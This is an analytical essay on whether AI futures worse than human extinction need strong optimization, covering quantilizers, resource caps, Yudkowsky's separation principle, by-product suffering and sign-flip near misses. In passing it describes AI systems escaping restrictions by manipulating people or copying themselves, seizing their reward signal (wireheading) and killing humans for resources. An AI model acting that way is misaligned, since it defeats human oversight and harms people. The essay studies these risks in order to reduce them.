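# Do AI outcomes worse than extinction require strong optimization?

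## The claim and the terms it uses

Research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence has mostly treated human extinction as the worst case. In the usual scenario, an AI pursues a goal that takes no account of people and kills everyone as a side effect of gathering the energy and material it needs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm, and that its severity depends on factors such as the AI's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world.

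A smaller literature looks at futures that are inhabited but worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, approach the idea through individual lives. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. They concede that the patients were judging prospects rather than reporting experience, but some people in very bad health do choose euthanasia where the law permits it. If a life can be worse than death, perhaps a civilization's whole future can be worse than extinction.

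How likely is an AI to bring about such a future? Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, thought it much less likely than extinction, because most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill us and only a narrow set would lead it to something worse. A hopeful claim about safety builds on that thought, in two steps:

1. The worst futures need strong optimization. An AI has to create minds, keep them in misery and control vast resources for a long time, and it won't do all that by accident.
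2. So limiting how hard an AI optimizes, and how much it acquires, should cut the most severe failures disproportionately, meaning by more than it cuts extinction.

The second step follows from the first only if the worst futures require more optimization than extinction does. Killing eight billion people who would rather live may also take strong optimization, and if it takes just as much, a limit on optimization would reduce both dangers equally. Yudkowsky himself proposed a different remedy, in which designers leave out of an early AI the information it would need to identify states worse than death. Limiting optimization is cruder, but it would work even when nobody knows in advance which terrible future they are avoiding.

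### Four futures

Four imaginary futures make the differences easier to see.

- A lifeless universe of paperclips. An AI with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone and turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Nobody remains to enjoy anything or to suffer.
- A permanently oppressed Earth. A regime that nobody can remove uses AI to keep billions of people in misery, on one planet. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a regime of this kind as an existential risk, alongside extinction, since humanity never recovers from it.
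- A galaxy of suffering worker programs. The AI wants something else entirely, but to get it the AI runs enormous numbers of programs that invent technology and coordinate its expansion through space, and these programs can suffer. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes this case. It is the standard example of by-product suffering: suffering that an agent causes while pursuing something else.
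- A universe arranged to maximize torment. Here suffering is the goal.

The worker galaxy is possible only if software can suffer, which is philosophically controversial. The universe of torment requires an agent that wants it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on the long-term future, describes a future in which some actors try to maximize the bad, but far fewer than try to maximize the good. An AI might also get close to the universe of torment through a near miss, in which its goals are almost right but contain an error that makes the result worse than an indifferent AI would produce. Gloor imagines designers who try to specify humanlike beings and good conditions for them but get the conditions wrong, so their AI fills the universe with miserable creatures.

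### Sign and scale

A future is "worse than extinction" if its total value is negative by any amount, so that an empty future would be better. In Sotala and Gloor's deliberately simple calculus, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. If the oppressed Earth holds five billion unhappy people and three billion who benefit from the regime, its total is −2 billion. That is worse than the paperclip universe, which scores zero, but only slightly worse by cosmic standards.

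If the regime fell after a century and a long, happy civilization followed, the total over everyone who ever lived would be positive. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish a "net suffering outcome", where the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point, from a "pan-generational" one, where they do so across all the lives that will ever exist. Without the word "permanently", the second of the four futures could still have a positive total across all lives.

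An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in hellish conditions, there would be 10^16 sufferers, more than a million times the number of people alive today. But if all the others were happy, a simple sum of happiness and suffering would be hugely positive, so an s-risk may not be worse than extinction. The oppressed Earth can be worse than extinction, but it involves too little suffering to be an s-risk.

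People who write about this switch between the two. An earlier version of LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering*, a wiki page on an online forum, held that a universe full of mildly unhappy experiences would be an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death. A later version replaced mild unhappiness with severe suffering and concluded that arguably all s-risks are fates worse than death. The earlier position makes more sense as a claim about how bad each life is than as a claim about the total, because a vast number of slightly negative lives adds up to a vast negative total. Scale includes both severity and scope, and *S-risks* (2017), a talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats them separately, describing an s-risk as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope.

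The severe tail is the set of rare AI failures that would do far more harm than extinction. The universe of torment clearly belongs in it. Whether the worker galaxy does too depends on how bad one thinks extinction is, and moral views differ sharply on that.

### Two readers who disagree

A classical utilitarian wants the greatest balance of happiness over suffering and counts the two symmetrically. As Sotala and Gloor describe the view, 10^20 miserable lives are as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. Suppose the best reachable future is worth +100, the paperclip universe 0 and the universe of torment −100 (the numbers are only illustrative). If humanity was otherwise heading for the best future, extinction is a loss of 100 and torment a loss of 200, so the worst physically possible outcome is only twice as bad as extinction. The oppressed Earth and the worker galaxy are each a loss of very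 slightly more than 100, because one planet, or one galaxy out of the tens of millions within reach, changes the total very little. The severe tail is therefore nearly empty for a classical utilitarian.

A suffering-focused reader gives much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. The strictest version counts only suffering, so the paperclip universe has a badness of 0 and torment a badness of 100, with no finite ratio between them. On this view, the worker galaxy is incomparably worse than any catastrophe in history. Less strict versions still object to killing everyone now alive, but they don't count the happy lives that never begin as much of a loss. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* adds a position in between, the Asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

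The classical utilitarian's answer depends on an assumption about the future humanity would otherwise have had. If the likely alternative to extinction is a mediocre future worth +1, extinction loses 1 and torment loses 101, so torment again counts as far worse than extinction. Forethought also considers a view on which extra happiness soon stops adding value while extra misery keeps subtracting it. Forethought has doubts about such views, but if one were true, the worst future could be more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best is above it.

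DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which weakens the case for working on them if one expects the future to go well. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether these risks deserve much attention.

### Three things one might limit

In this literature, optimization means searching among possible actions for ones that score well on an objective. "Limiting" an AI can mean limiting the strength of its search, the size of its goal or the resources it holds, and each of these limits fails in a different way.

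Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a wiki article on AI alignment, gives the example of a very capable AI asked to paint one car pink. The objective scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing to the score. Although this goal looks satiable, meaning that an AI can almost fully meet it with few resources, the AI can never be perfectly certain that the car is pink, and a 0.9999 chance of success is better than a 0.999 chance. If turning every reachable galaxy into pink cars would raise the chance a little further, then that is the best available plan, and an AI with no limit on its search or its resources will carry it out. If the machinery that does the work runs on programs that can suffer, the result is the worker galaxy.

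The search was part of the problem there. The AI is a maximizer, meaning it picks the option that scores highest on its objective. That is dangerous because designers nearly always have to give an AI a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates what they want. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical AI tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Selecting hard for a proxy can break the proxy's connection to what people care about, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents.

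A mild optimizer does not aim for the highest-scoring option. The best-known design is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution, a trusted spread of actions such as the ones a human might take. It ranks these actions by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction, q. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but a very hard search might go straight to the rotten one. MIRI reports that when q is one tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution.

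KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an AI's distribution of actions has departed from a trusted base distribution. It is zero when the two match, and it grows as the AI favors actions that are rare under the base distribution. Sampling only from the top tenth of the base distribution gives a divergence of about 2.3 nats, and sampling only from the top hundredth gives about 4.6.

None of this limits the size of the goal or the AI's resources. Arbital points out that an AI which searches only mildly might still find a "weak" solution that fills galaxies with pink cars. Designers might add an impact penalty, a term in the objective that penalizes the AI for changing the world beyond its task. A maximizer would then try to reduce that penalty to the last decimal place, which leads to strange behavior and makes the AI more likely to exploit any flaw in how the designers measured impact.

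A resource cap limits the computing power, energy, money or matter that an AI may control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends a similar approach called bounded autonomy, in which AI systems carry out well-scoped tasks with a clearly limited set of resources. The paper says that this arguably sacrifices little value, but that limiting the amount of search is probably not worthwhile because it weakens an AI's planning in general. The weakness of a resource cap is that it leaves the AI's goal and search unchanged, so it protects people only as long as the AI can't get around it.

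### What "disproportionately" means

A limit cuts the severe tail disproportionately if it reduces the probability of severe outcomes by a larger factor than the probability of extinction. Suppose an AI project has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing the universe of torment, and a limit on its search lowers these to 5% and 0.001%. Extinction is now half as likely and torment a hundred times less likely, so the claim holds. If the chance of torment had fallen only to 0.05%, both risks would have halved, and the claim would be false even though everyone would be safer.

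A large factor doesn't always mean a large benefit. In the first case, the chance of extinction falls by five percentage points and the chance of torment by less than 0.1 percentage points. Using the earlier illustrative figures for how bad each outcome is, a classical utilitarian who expects the best future gets about 25 times as much benefit from the lower chance of extinction as from the lower chance of torment. For a strictly suffering-focused reader, all of the benefit comes from the lower chance of torment.

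A limit can also meet the definition without making failure any rarer. Gloor is interested in "fail-safe" measures, which make an AI's failure less bad if control is lost, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* takes up the same suggestion. For example, a measure might turn 99 of every 100 torment outcomes into plain extinction and do nothing else. The chance of torment would drop from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the chance of extinction would rise from 10% to 10.099%. On the illustrative numbers, the classical utilitarian and the reader who counts only suffering would value this measure equally, because both count the change from torment to extinction as a move from −100 to 0.

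## The argument that the worst futures are small and costly targets

Spelled out as premises, the argument behind the hopeful claim looks like this:

1. A severe future needs three ingredients: minds that can suffer, the resources to run them in enormous numbers, and a process that keeps them suffering despite decay, interference and all the other uses for the same resources.
2. Most simple goals give an AI no reason to supply any of this. An AI with such a goal merely kills everyone.
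3. An AI that optimizes weakly, or has few resources, can't supply all three ingredients.
4. So limits on optimization and resources should block severe futures even when they fail to prevent extinction.

This argument is plausible mostly because the worst futures need upkeep and extinction does not. Extinction is permanent even if the AI that caused it breaks down the next day. An AI that keeps a population in misery has to feed or power it, repair it and stop anyone from rescuing it. If the AI fails after ten years, the misery probably ends too.

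### Keeping far away from the worst designs

The second premise comes from Yudkowsky, who based a design principle on it. He calls a catastrophe worse than extinction "hyperexistential". Under his principle, separation from hyperexistential risk, designers should keep an AI far from any design that would cause such a catastrophe. Distance here means distance in "design space", the space of all possible AI designs, where two designs are neighbors if a small change turns one into the other.

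Designers can't keep that kind of distance from ordinary catastrophes. An AI powerful enough to save the world is also powerful enough to destroy it if its internal limits fail, so designs that kill everyone take up very large regions of the design space around any really useful AI. Engineers can at best prevent the errors that lead to those designs. Yudkowsky compares this to a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 to get 34, which nobody worries about even though its design is very close to that of a calculator that gets −34.

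Fates worse than death are different, on his view, because the AI has to want or identify particular terrible states, and few designs do. Designers can therefore avoid those designs and any similar to them. They will still make mistakes, but a mistake usually produces a design close to the intended one. If no design that close leads to an outcome worse than extinction, reaching such an outcome would take a good deal of bad luck beyond the mistake itself.

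The neighborhood to avoid surrounds an AI that contains a complete and accurate account of human values. Let V be a function that scores every outcome by how good it is. An AI that maximizes V would be wonderful and one that maximizes −V would be the worst thing possible, yet only a minus sign separates them. The same account of human values also picks out the most effective threat that anyone could make against the AI. Yudkowsky's advice for an early AI follows from this:

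- Don't represent human values in full, and especially not the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. Don't tell the AI to learn all human values either, because whatever lets it find the best outcomes also lets it find the worst.
- Penalize impact in general, apart from effects that the operators have approved. The AI then avoids terrible effects along with all the others, without needing a description of them.
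- If the AI learns from examples that people label, give "dead" and "worse than dead" the same label, "bad".

An AI built this way could still be disastrous if someone reversed its objective, but it wouldn't contain the information needed to work out which states are worse than death.

Yudkowsky also considers an easier fix, which is to add a decoy term to the AI's objective that makes some harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a certain string written on it, the worst thing in the universe. An AI with its objective reversed would then fill the universe with that paper. But a clever AI would notice that nobody would make such paper unless the AI's own objective singled it out, so it would drop the term when it built its successor. The term might survive if the decoy were an event that sometimes happens anyway and carried only a little weight.

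Two readers raised objections beneath Yudkowsky's article. One pointed out that an AI that labels death and worse-than-death alike won't choose death when those are the only options, and won't help a severely ill person who is begging to die. This is a real drawback, though probably an acceptable one if design errors are more common than such forced choices. The other reader couldn't picture a way of learning what people value that doesn't teach the AI just as much about what they hate. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, the AI has to compare that with being in pain.

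The second objection seems harder to answer. An AI trained on a large body of human writing will know a lot about torture, whatever labels its designers use. That knowledge may matter only if it feeds into the AI's goals, but Yudkowsky himself allows that simple errors might recover V even from an AI trained on a single "bad" label.

He also hedges the central claim, that hyperexistential catastrophes are narrow special cases, with "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so". He gives no proof or estimate of how narrow they are.

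### Do simple goals merely kill everyone?

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. The argument for it builds on the usual scenario, in which an AI kills everyone while gathering materials. People would probably object to losing their surroundings, which gives the AI a reason to kill them first. Even a slightly wrong goal could lead to this outcome, and people can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to express in terms of physics. Restrictions won't hold a powerful enough AI, because it can manipulate people, copy itself elsewhere, dismantle the barriers or do something nobody foresaw.

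The words "pursued to the extreme" restrict the hypothesis to the limit of extreme optimization, and Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether it is true even there. They also leave aside how much optimization it would take to kill everyone, which is what the hopeful claim depends on. Extinction probably takes less optimization than a severe future, since releasing an engineered disease is easier than running a galaxy of suffering programs. But that is a guess about particular methods, and the general argument doesn't establish it.

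Formal models may not help much. Kovarik and colleagues list conditions that an informative model would have to meet. For example, the AI must be able to dismantle almost anything around it, extinction must be a possible outcome, and "harm" can't simply be one of the AI's actions. Experts must also be able to solve the model. The researchers suspect that testing their hypothesis formally might be exceedingly difficult. Modeling the worst futures would be harder still, because the model would also have to represent minds that can suffer.

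The second premise has other gaps. An AI with a simple goal might not kill everyone. Forethought mentions one that takes control but conserves human beings, much as people have conserved giant pandas. Even if the AI does kill everyone, the machinery it builds afterwards might still be able to suffer. It is also unclear how many real AIs would have simple goals in the relevant sense. Developers want AIs to do things that people care about, so they have good reason to give AIs goals that refer to people and their wellbeing.

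### Which futures need all three ingredients

The universe of torment fits the argument best, because someone has to supply the minds, the resources and the upkeep, and the only reason to supply them is to create the torment.

The worker galaxy also has all three ingredients, but there the AI supplies them to get the workers' labor. It builds the workers, powers them and keeps them running, and their suffering takes no extra resources. A resource cap would prevent this future if it held. But the AI never has to search for suffering, so it offers little protection that suffering is a small target.

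On the oppressed Earth, the minds already exist and one planet supports them, so the regime only has to supply the upkeep. This future is too small to be a counterexample to the first premise, but it counts against the broader idea that every outcome worse than extinction needs vast resources. The paperclip universe takes far more matter and energy than the oppressed Earth, although it contains no suffering.

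Keeping such a future in place might not take many resources once a capable AI exists. Forethought points out that an AI tasked with enforcing a constitution could do so indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and reload the original to check that its goals hadn't drifted. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, because the distances are enormous and defenders could put up protective clouds of dust. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the present-day example of North Korea, which has an economy of only about $30 billion but can threaten enough damage to deter others from intervening.

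The third premise is better supported where it concerns resources. Sotala and Gloor cited an estimate that a star like the Sun could support 10^25 minds, which comes to about 38 watts per mind. At that rate, a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would run about 26 million minds. Tormenting all of them would be an atrocity, but far from an astronomical one. Running 10^16 minds, as in the earlier example of an s-risk, would take about twice as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. More efficient computers would need less power, but a strict cap on energy should still keep an AI well below that scale.

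There is no equally simple calculation for weak optimization. A mild optimizer's actions depend on the base distribution it starts from, and therefore on whose behavior that distribution reflects.

### What "narrow" could mean

Yudkowsky calls hyperexistential catastrophes narrow targets, and "narrow" could mean several things.

Calling the worst futures a small target could mean that they are rare among possible outcomes. Very few arrangements of matter contain suffering minds, but very few contain paperclips either, so we can't infer from this kind of rarity which one an AI will make. Forethought warns against a similar mistake about very good futures. The fact that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car doesn't make General Motors unlikely to produce one.

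"Narrow" could also mean hard to describe, and researchers can measure this kind of narrowness in bits. How hard the universe of torment is to describe depends on what the AI already knows. A full description from scratch would have to cover what a mind is and what hurts it, which sounds long and difficult. But if the AI already has a full account of human values, "the opposite of that" is a very short description.

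It could also mean expensive to maintain, which has little to do with the other two meanings. A long password is almost impossible to guess but takes little effort to type, and a heated outdoor pool in Antarctica is easy to describe but very expensive to run.

These safeguards rely on different senses in which the worst futures could be small or costly targets. A resource cap helps if those futures take a lot of resources to create. Yudkowsky's advice helps if they are hard to describe, since it works by keeping the description out of the AI. A limit on search, such as a quantilizer, helps if they are rare among the things the AI would otherwise have done. So showing that torment at cosmic scale would take a lot of resources supports a resource cap, but doesn't show whether a quantilizer would help.

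### Who would aim at a bad future?

A target's small size makes it unlikely to be hit only when nothing is aiming at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point about very good futures. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet people have built many aircraft and natural selection has produced flight more than once. People might reach a near-ideal future in the same way, and presumably they might also reach a terrible one if enough of them wanted it.

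The main reason for optimism is that most people don't aim at bad outcomes, and Forethought expects far fewer future actors to aim at the bad than at the good. Trade might improve the odds further. If most people don't care much about the welfare of digital minds, but treating those minds decently costs very little, a minority who do care could pay the rest to do it. That should help with suffering that comes from indifference. It would do less about people who want others to suffer, and bargaining also creates opportunities for threats.

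Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, argues against a more ambitious claim that the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in 2013. Christiano argued that selection favors patience, because the people who care most about the far future will put the most effort into shaping it. Their values will therefore eventually dominate, and Christiano expected those values to be only modestly worse than his own.

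Crawford replies that fanatics care about the far future too. In one of his simulations, people who share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. A fanatical group starts at 0.2% and spreads at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. Christiano's group grows to just over 20% of the population and then declines, while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, so the simulation illustrates a possibility rather than a forecast. He adds that people with no interest in the far future can still change it drastically, and may be more willing to take radical steps because they worry less about the consequences.

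Crawford also argues that there are many ways for the future to go badly and fewer for it to go well. He and Yudkowsky can both be right, though their views sound opposed. Crawford counts a future as bad if it falls well short of what he and people like him value, so an empty universe counts too. The futures in the severe tail could be a tiny part of that large set.

Some people say they want a future like that. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* surveyed adults in six countries and kept 1,084 of the 3,082 responses after screening. It counted only people who met three conditions: they agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever; they chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain; and they thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain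 and Pakistan met all three, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These numbers probably overstate how many people would act on such views. The samples came from online panels and weren't representative, many participants contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and agreeing with an abstract statement about hell doesn't mean someone would build one. The essay acknowledges all this, and notes that its authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed creating a technological hell. Still, if only one in a hundred of those who agreed meant it, that would be more than one person in a thousand. The essay warns that advanced AI could let such people inflict extreme suffering on a vast scale "at relatively small cost".

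Even if few people aim for bad outcomes, they could do a lot of damage if suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness. Shulman (2012) argues in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that "hedonium", hardware optimized to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, would be as efficient as "dolorium", its equivalent for pain. Human experience suggests otherwise, because it is much easier to cause someone terrible pain than great joy, but Forethought offers an evolutionary explanation for this asymmetry. An animal can be killed within minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, while nothing that happens in a few minutes can improve those chances by as much. Minds that didn't evolve under that pressure might be capable of joys as intense as the worst pains.

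Knutsson objects that Shulman leaves out the cost of creating the hardware and its software, which may be lower for pain than for pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether the scale is symmetric. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent, so nothing on the positive side matches the worst agony.

Suppose 99% of the universe's resources go to producing pleasure and 1% to producing pain. If a unit of each takes the same resources, the result is 99 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. If a unit of pain takes only a hundredth as much, the result is 99 units of pleasure and 100 of pain. That future is worse than extinction if we simply subtract pain from pleasure, even though hardly anyone wanted it to be. A split like this is plausible. Forethought thinks that different groups may divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement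 begins, and then hold their territories indefinitely.

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* lists arguments on both sides and concludes that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive". This describes the average across all futures, so it could be true even if the very worst ones are extremely unlikely.

The number of people who want suffering also affects how well a limit on search would work. If an AI's base distribution reflects the behavior of ordinary people, plans for mass torture will be very rare in it, and a mild optimizer will seldom pick one. If a fanatic supplies both the objective and the base distribution, such plans may be common. The AI would then need very little search to find one, and of these limits only a resource cap would still offer much protection.

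## Counterexamples: by-products, near misses, threats and small permanent harms

An AI can cause suffering without having it as a goal. Suffering could be a by-product of another project, or result from a small error in otherwise good goals. An AI might also create suffering to put pressure on a rival that cares about preventing it. And if a future only has to be worse than extinction to count, one badly governed planet is enough. These four kinds of counterexample challenge different parts of the argument, and the limits on search, goals and resources are not equally effective against them.

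### Suffering as a by-product

Gloor suggests several reasons why an AI with a simple goal might create minds that suffer, contrary to the argument's assumption. Besides running worker programs, an AI might simulate the evolution of life many times, on computers the size of planets, to learn about human psychology or estimate how common aliens are and what they want. Those simulations might be detailed enough to contain creatures with feelings. The AI might also go to war with another expanding AI where their territories meet.

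It isn't clear whether useful programs would suffer. Evolution has produced many minds that can, which Gloor takes as weak evidence that such minds are among the easiest to build. Sotala and Gloor also give a reason to expect more misery than joy. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions push an animal toward a specific response, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI running a command economy would benefit from workers that respond to trouble in fixed ways, but it might have no use for workers that accumulate resources of their own. All of this is speculative, and if suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model, few worker programs may be capable of it.

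Kinder goals would not necessarily solve the problem either. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and accepts an estimate that each second of delay means 10^14 fewer of them. The AI might use workers that suffer if they were ready sooner than painless ones. Gloor thinks an AI willing to compromise with people who prioritize reducing suffering could avoid most of this harm, perhaps while giving up no more than 15% of the happiness it would otherwise create.

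Suffering as a by-product takes a lot of resources, but the AI doesn't have to search for ways to cause it. The AI only has to search well enough to settle space and run an economy there, so limiting its search does little unless it prevents this expansion. The limit might even increase suffering, though this is a guess. A powerful search may find worker designs that don't suffer, while an AI that stays close to familiar designs might copy animal brains, including their capacity for pain.

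The best reply is that a resource cap limits the harm whether or not the AI knows that its workers suffer. A second reply is that painless workers may be easy to design. DiGiovanni compares the danger to slavery, in which owners permitted most of the suffering, rather than aiming for it, because they gave the victims little moral consideration. If an AI would give up almost nothing by avoiding the suffering, even a little consideration would prevent it. But an AI with no concern at all would still create suffering minds for the slightest advantage.

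### Why a smaller goal can be worse

One might expect an AI with a modest goal to cause fewer by-products. Gloor argues that it could cause more, because of opportunity cost, which is what an agent gives up by using a resource for one thing rather than another. He compares two AIs:

- A paperclip maximizer wants as many paperclips as possible. Every bit of matter and energy that it spends on worker programs or simulations is unavailable for paperclips, so it keeps them to a minimum.
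- A paperclip protector cares only about keeping a single paperclip safe. It has no other use for its resources, so it can spend an entire galaxy on computations that make the paperclip slightly safer.

A toy calculation illustrates how large the difference could be. Suppose each AI controls a galaxy and spends a share *c* of it on computation. The maximizer turns the rest into paperclips, and computation makes its factories more efficient, but with diminishing returns. If their efficiency is *c*/(*c* + 0.0001), the number of paperclips is proportional to (1 − *c*) × *c*/(*c* + 0.0001), which is highest when *c* is about 1%. The protector already has its paperclip. If more computation always lowers the chance of losing it, even by a trillionth, the best value of *c* is 100%. The protector therefore does about a hundred times as much computation as the maximizer.

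The numbers are invented, and the maximizer is not safe either. One star can support an estimated 10^25 minds, so 1% of its resources would still support 10^23.

The protector is an extreme case of the AI that wanted one pink car. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a similar AI that wants only ten paperclips but never stops checking the count. Gloor also worries about AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal measures how well the system is doing. Such an AI might take control of the signal and set it to the maximum, which is known as wireheading. It would then have a signal to protect instead of a paperclip, and might settle other galaxies to keep the signal safe. It is uncertain whether AIs trained this way would come to care about the signal itself.

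Gloor concludes that we should steer away from protector-like AIs if we can't control what an AI wants. This counts against the hopeful claim, because a satiable goal was one of the limits that were supposed to help. If the AI searches at full strength and has no resource cap, making its goal smaller could lead to more suffering.

He adds a caveat about compromise. If a protector and a maximizer each controlled a galaxy, the protector would have almost no use for most of its matter, so it might let the maximizer turn that matter into paperclips in return for help with protection. Most of both galaxies would then become paperclips, with little left over for computation. But this requires the protector to have a trading partner, and the two to trust each other.

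Once the AI has done the basic planning, a thick shell of rock may protect a paperclip better than more computation would, and rock can't suffer. The argument also depends on the AI caring about arbitrarily small improvements. An AI that stopped at 99.99% confidence would have no reason to take over a second star. So a satiable goal may be dangerous by itself but much safer when combined with a limit on search or resources.

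### Near misses

Real AIs will probably have goals that refer to people, which makes it less reassuring that most simple goals are indifferent to suffering. DiGiovanni points out that nearly successful training makes suffering an important factor in the AI's decisions. A remaining error could then make the AI seek out suffering.

Reducing Suffering, a website by the researcher Brian Tomasik, describes two near misses. The first, SignFlip, is the minus-sign error that worried Yudkowsky. In this scenario, an AI has a perfect account of human values, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory, and the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

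Error-correcting memory would prevent the cosmic-ray error, but people also leave out minus signs by mistake. Tomasik recalls an email from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, in which a staff member called a hackers' message "legitimate" when he meant to write "illegitimate". The two missing letters helped the hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. AI developers have had a similar accident in training, though with low stakes. Sanity checks and independent teams could catch many such errors.

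The second near miss, MisconfiguredMinds, is a version of Gloor's universe of miserable creatures. People ask for happy minds, but the AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so even without a sign flip the creatures suffer from depression, anxiety or other severe mental illness. Sotala and Gloor describe another way of getting values almost right, in which an AI gives too much weight to values that people once held. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought mattered more to avoid than the pain.

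The two cases differ in their density of suffering, the amount of suffering they produce from given resources. The SignFlip AI looks for the arrangement that contains the most suffering, while in MisconfiguredMinds the suffering is incidental, so Tomasik expects its density to be vastly lower. If it were a million times lower, a million stars full of misconfigured minds would contain as much suffering as one star under SignFlip. MisconfiguredMinds needs huge resources to become a cosmic disaster, but SignFlip could be horrifying even with modest resources, though it needs a strong search to reach its full density.

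### One in a million

Tomasik uses SignFlip to ask whether it's safe to give an AI any concern for suffering. Suppose the most suffering the reachable universe could contain is 1 unit, and by default the future will contain a millionth of a unit on average. Values that oppose suffering can then reduce that average by at most a millionth of a unit. But if an AI has those values and someone flips their sign, suffering rises to 1 unit. If the probability of SignFlip is more than one in a million, the values do more harm than good on average.

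He calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is right. The default figure is an illustration, and the conclusion depends on it. If by-products were common enough to raise the default to a thousandth, giving an AI concern for suffering would be worthwhile as long as the chance of SignFlip stayed below about one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the values work perfectly unless they are flipped. Still, it explains why someone who wants to prevent suffering might not want an early AI to share that aim. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to keep terrible states out of the AI's goals.

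An AI that valued happiness and ignored suffering would be relatively safe under SignFlip, because the reversed AI would only try to prevent happiness. But without the reversal, it would try to fill the universe with happy minds, which is how MisconfiguredMinds begins. An AI that cared only about reducing suffering wouldn't create those minds, but it would be catastrophic if reversed.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested an alternative in which designers choose two excellent outcomes, give one a score of 1 and the other a score of −1, and give everything else 0. An AI that maximizes this score aims for the first outcome, and an AI that minimizes it aims for the second. This solution depends on assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes are possible. It also requires designers to describe both outcomes correctly, so it does nothing about MisconfiguredMinds.

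### More alignment can mean more near misses

Near misses also complicate the usual case for alignment research, which tries to make AIs pursue what people intend. According to Tomasik, the risk of a near miss rises to a peak and then falls as alignment research progresses. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, when AIs end up with goals like making paperclips, and zero again with perfect alignment research. Nobody knows which side of the peak we're on, so we can't tell whether a little more research would make a near miss more likely.

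The curve leaves out every other source of suffering. Tomasik doubts that near-miss AIs are clearly worse overall than paperclip maximizers. An AI with almost human values might create many unhappy minds but still refuse to torture them, while a paperclip maximizer would run simulations of unbearable pain if they were useful. In a later essay, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor similarly argues that the great majority of near misses probably contain no more suffering than ordinary failures, but that the worst could be exceptionally bad. Gloor recommends starting with a low-impact AI that makes the world more stable without fully representing human values, which would give people more time before they attempt anything that could end in a near miss.

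### A mild optimizer with its sign flipped

Mild optimization looks unusually good against SignFlip. Flipping the sign of a quantilizer's objective reverses its ranking of actions, so it picks from the worst fraction *q* of the base distribution instead of the best.

Suppose *q* is one tenth and one in a million actions in the base distribution would start an atrocity. A quantilizer that works properly will almost never choose one of these actions, because it ranks them near the bottom. After the flip, they all fall in the tenth it chooses from, so each choice has a one in 100,000 chance of starting an atrocity. A flipped maximizer would always choose the worst available action.

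The quantilizer can't do worse than this because it multiplies the probability of any action by at most ten, whatever its objective. The flipped AI would usually do the sort of harm careless or spiteful people do. Its operators would probably notice and turn it off before it did anything much worse.

The protection is incomplete. An AI that made 100,000 independent choices of this kind would have about a 63% chance of starting at least one atrocity. MisconfiguredMinds is a harder case, because if ordinary people would approve a plan to create billions of digital minds, such plans may be common in the base distribution. A mild optimizer could then easily choose one without realizing that the minds would suffer.

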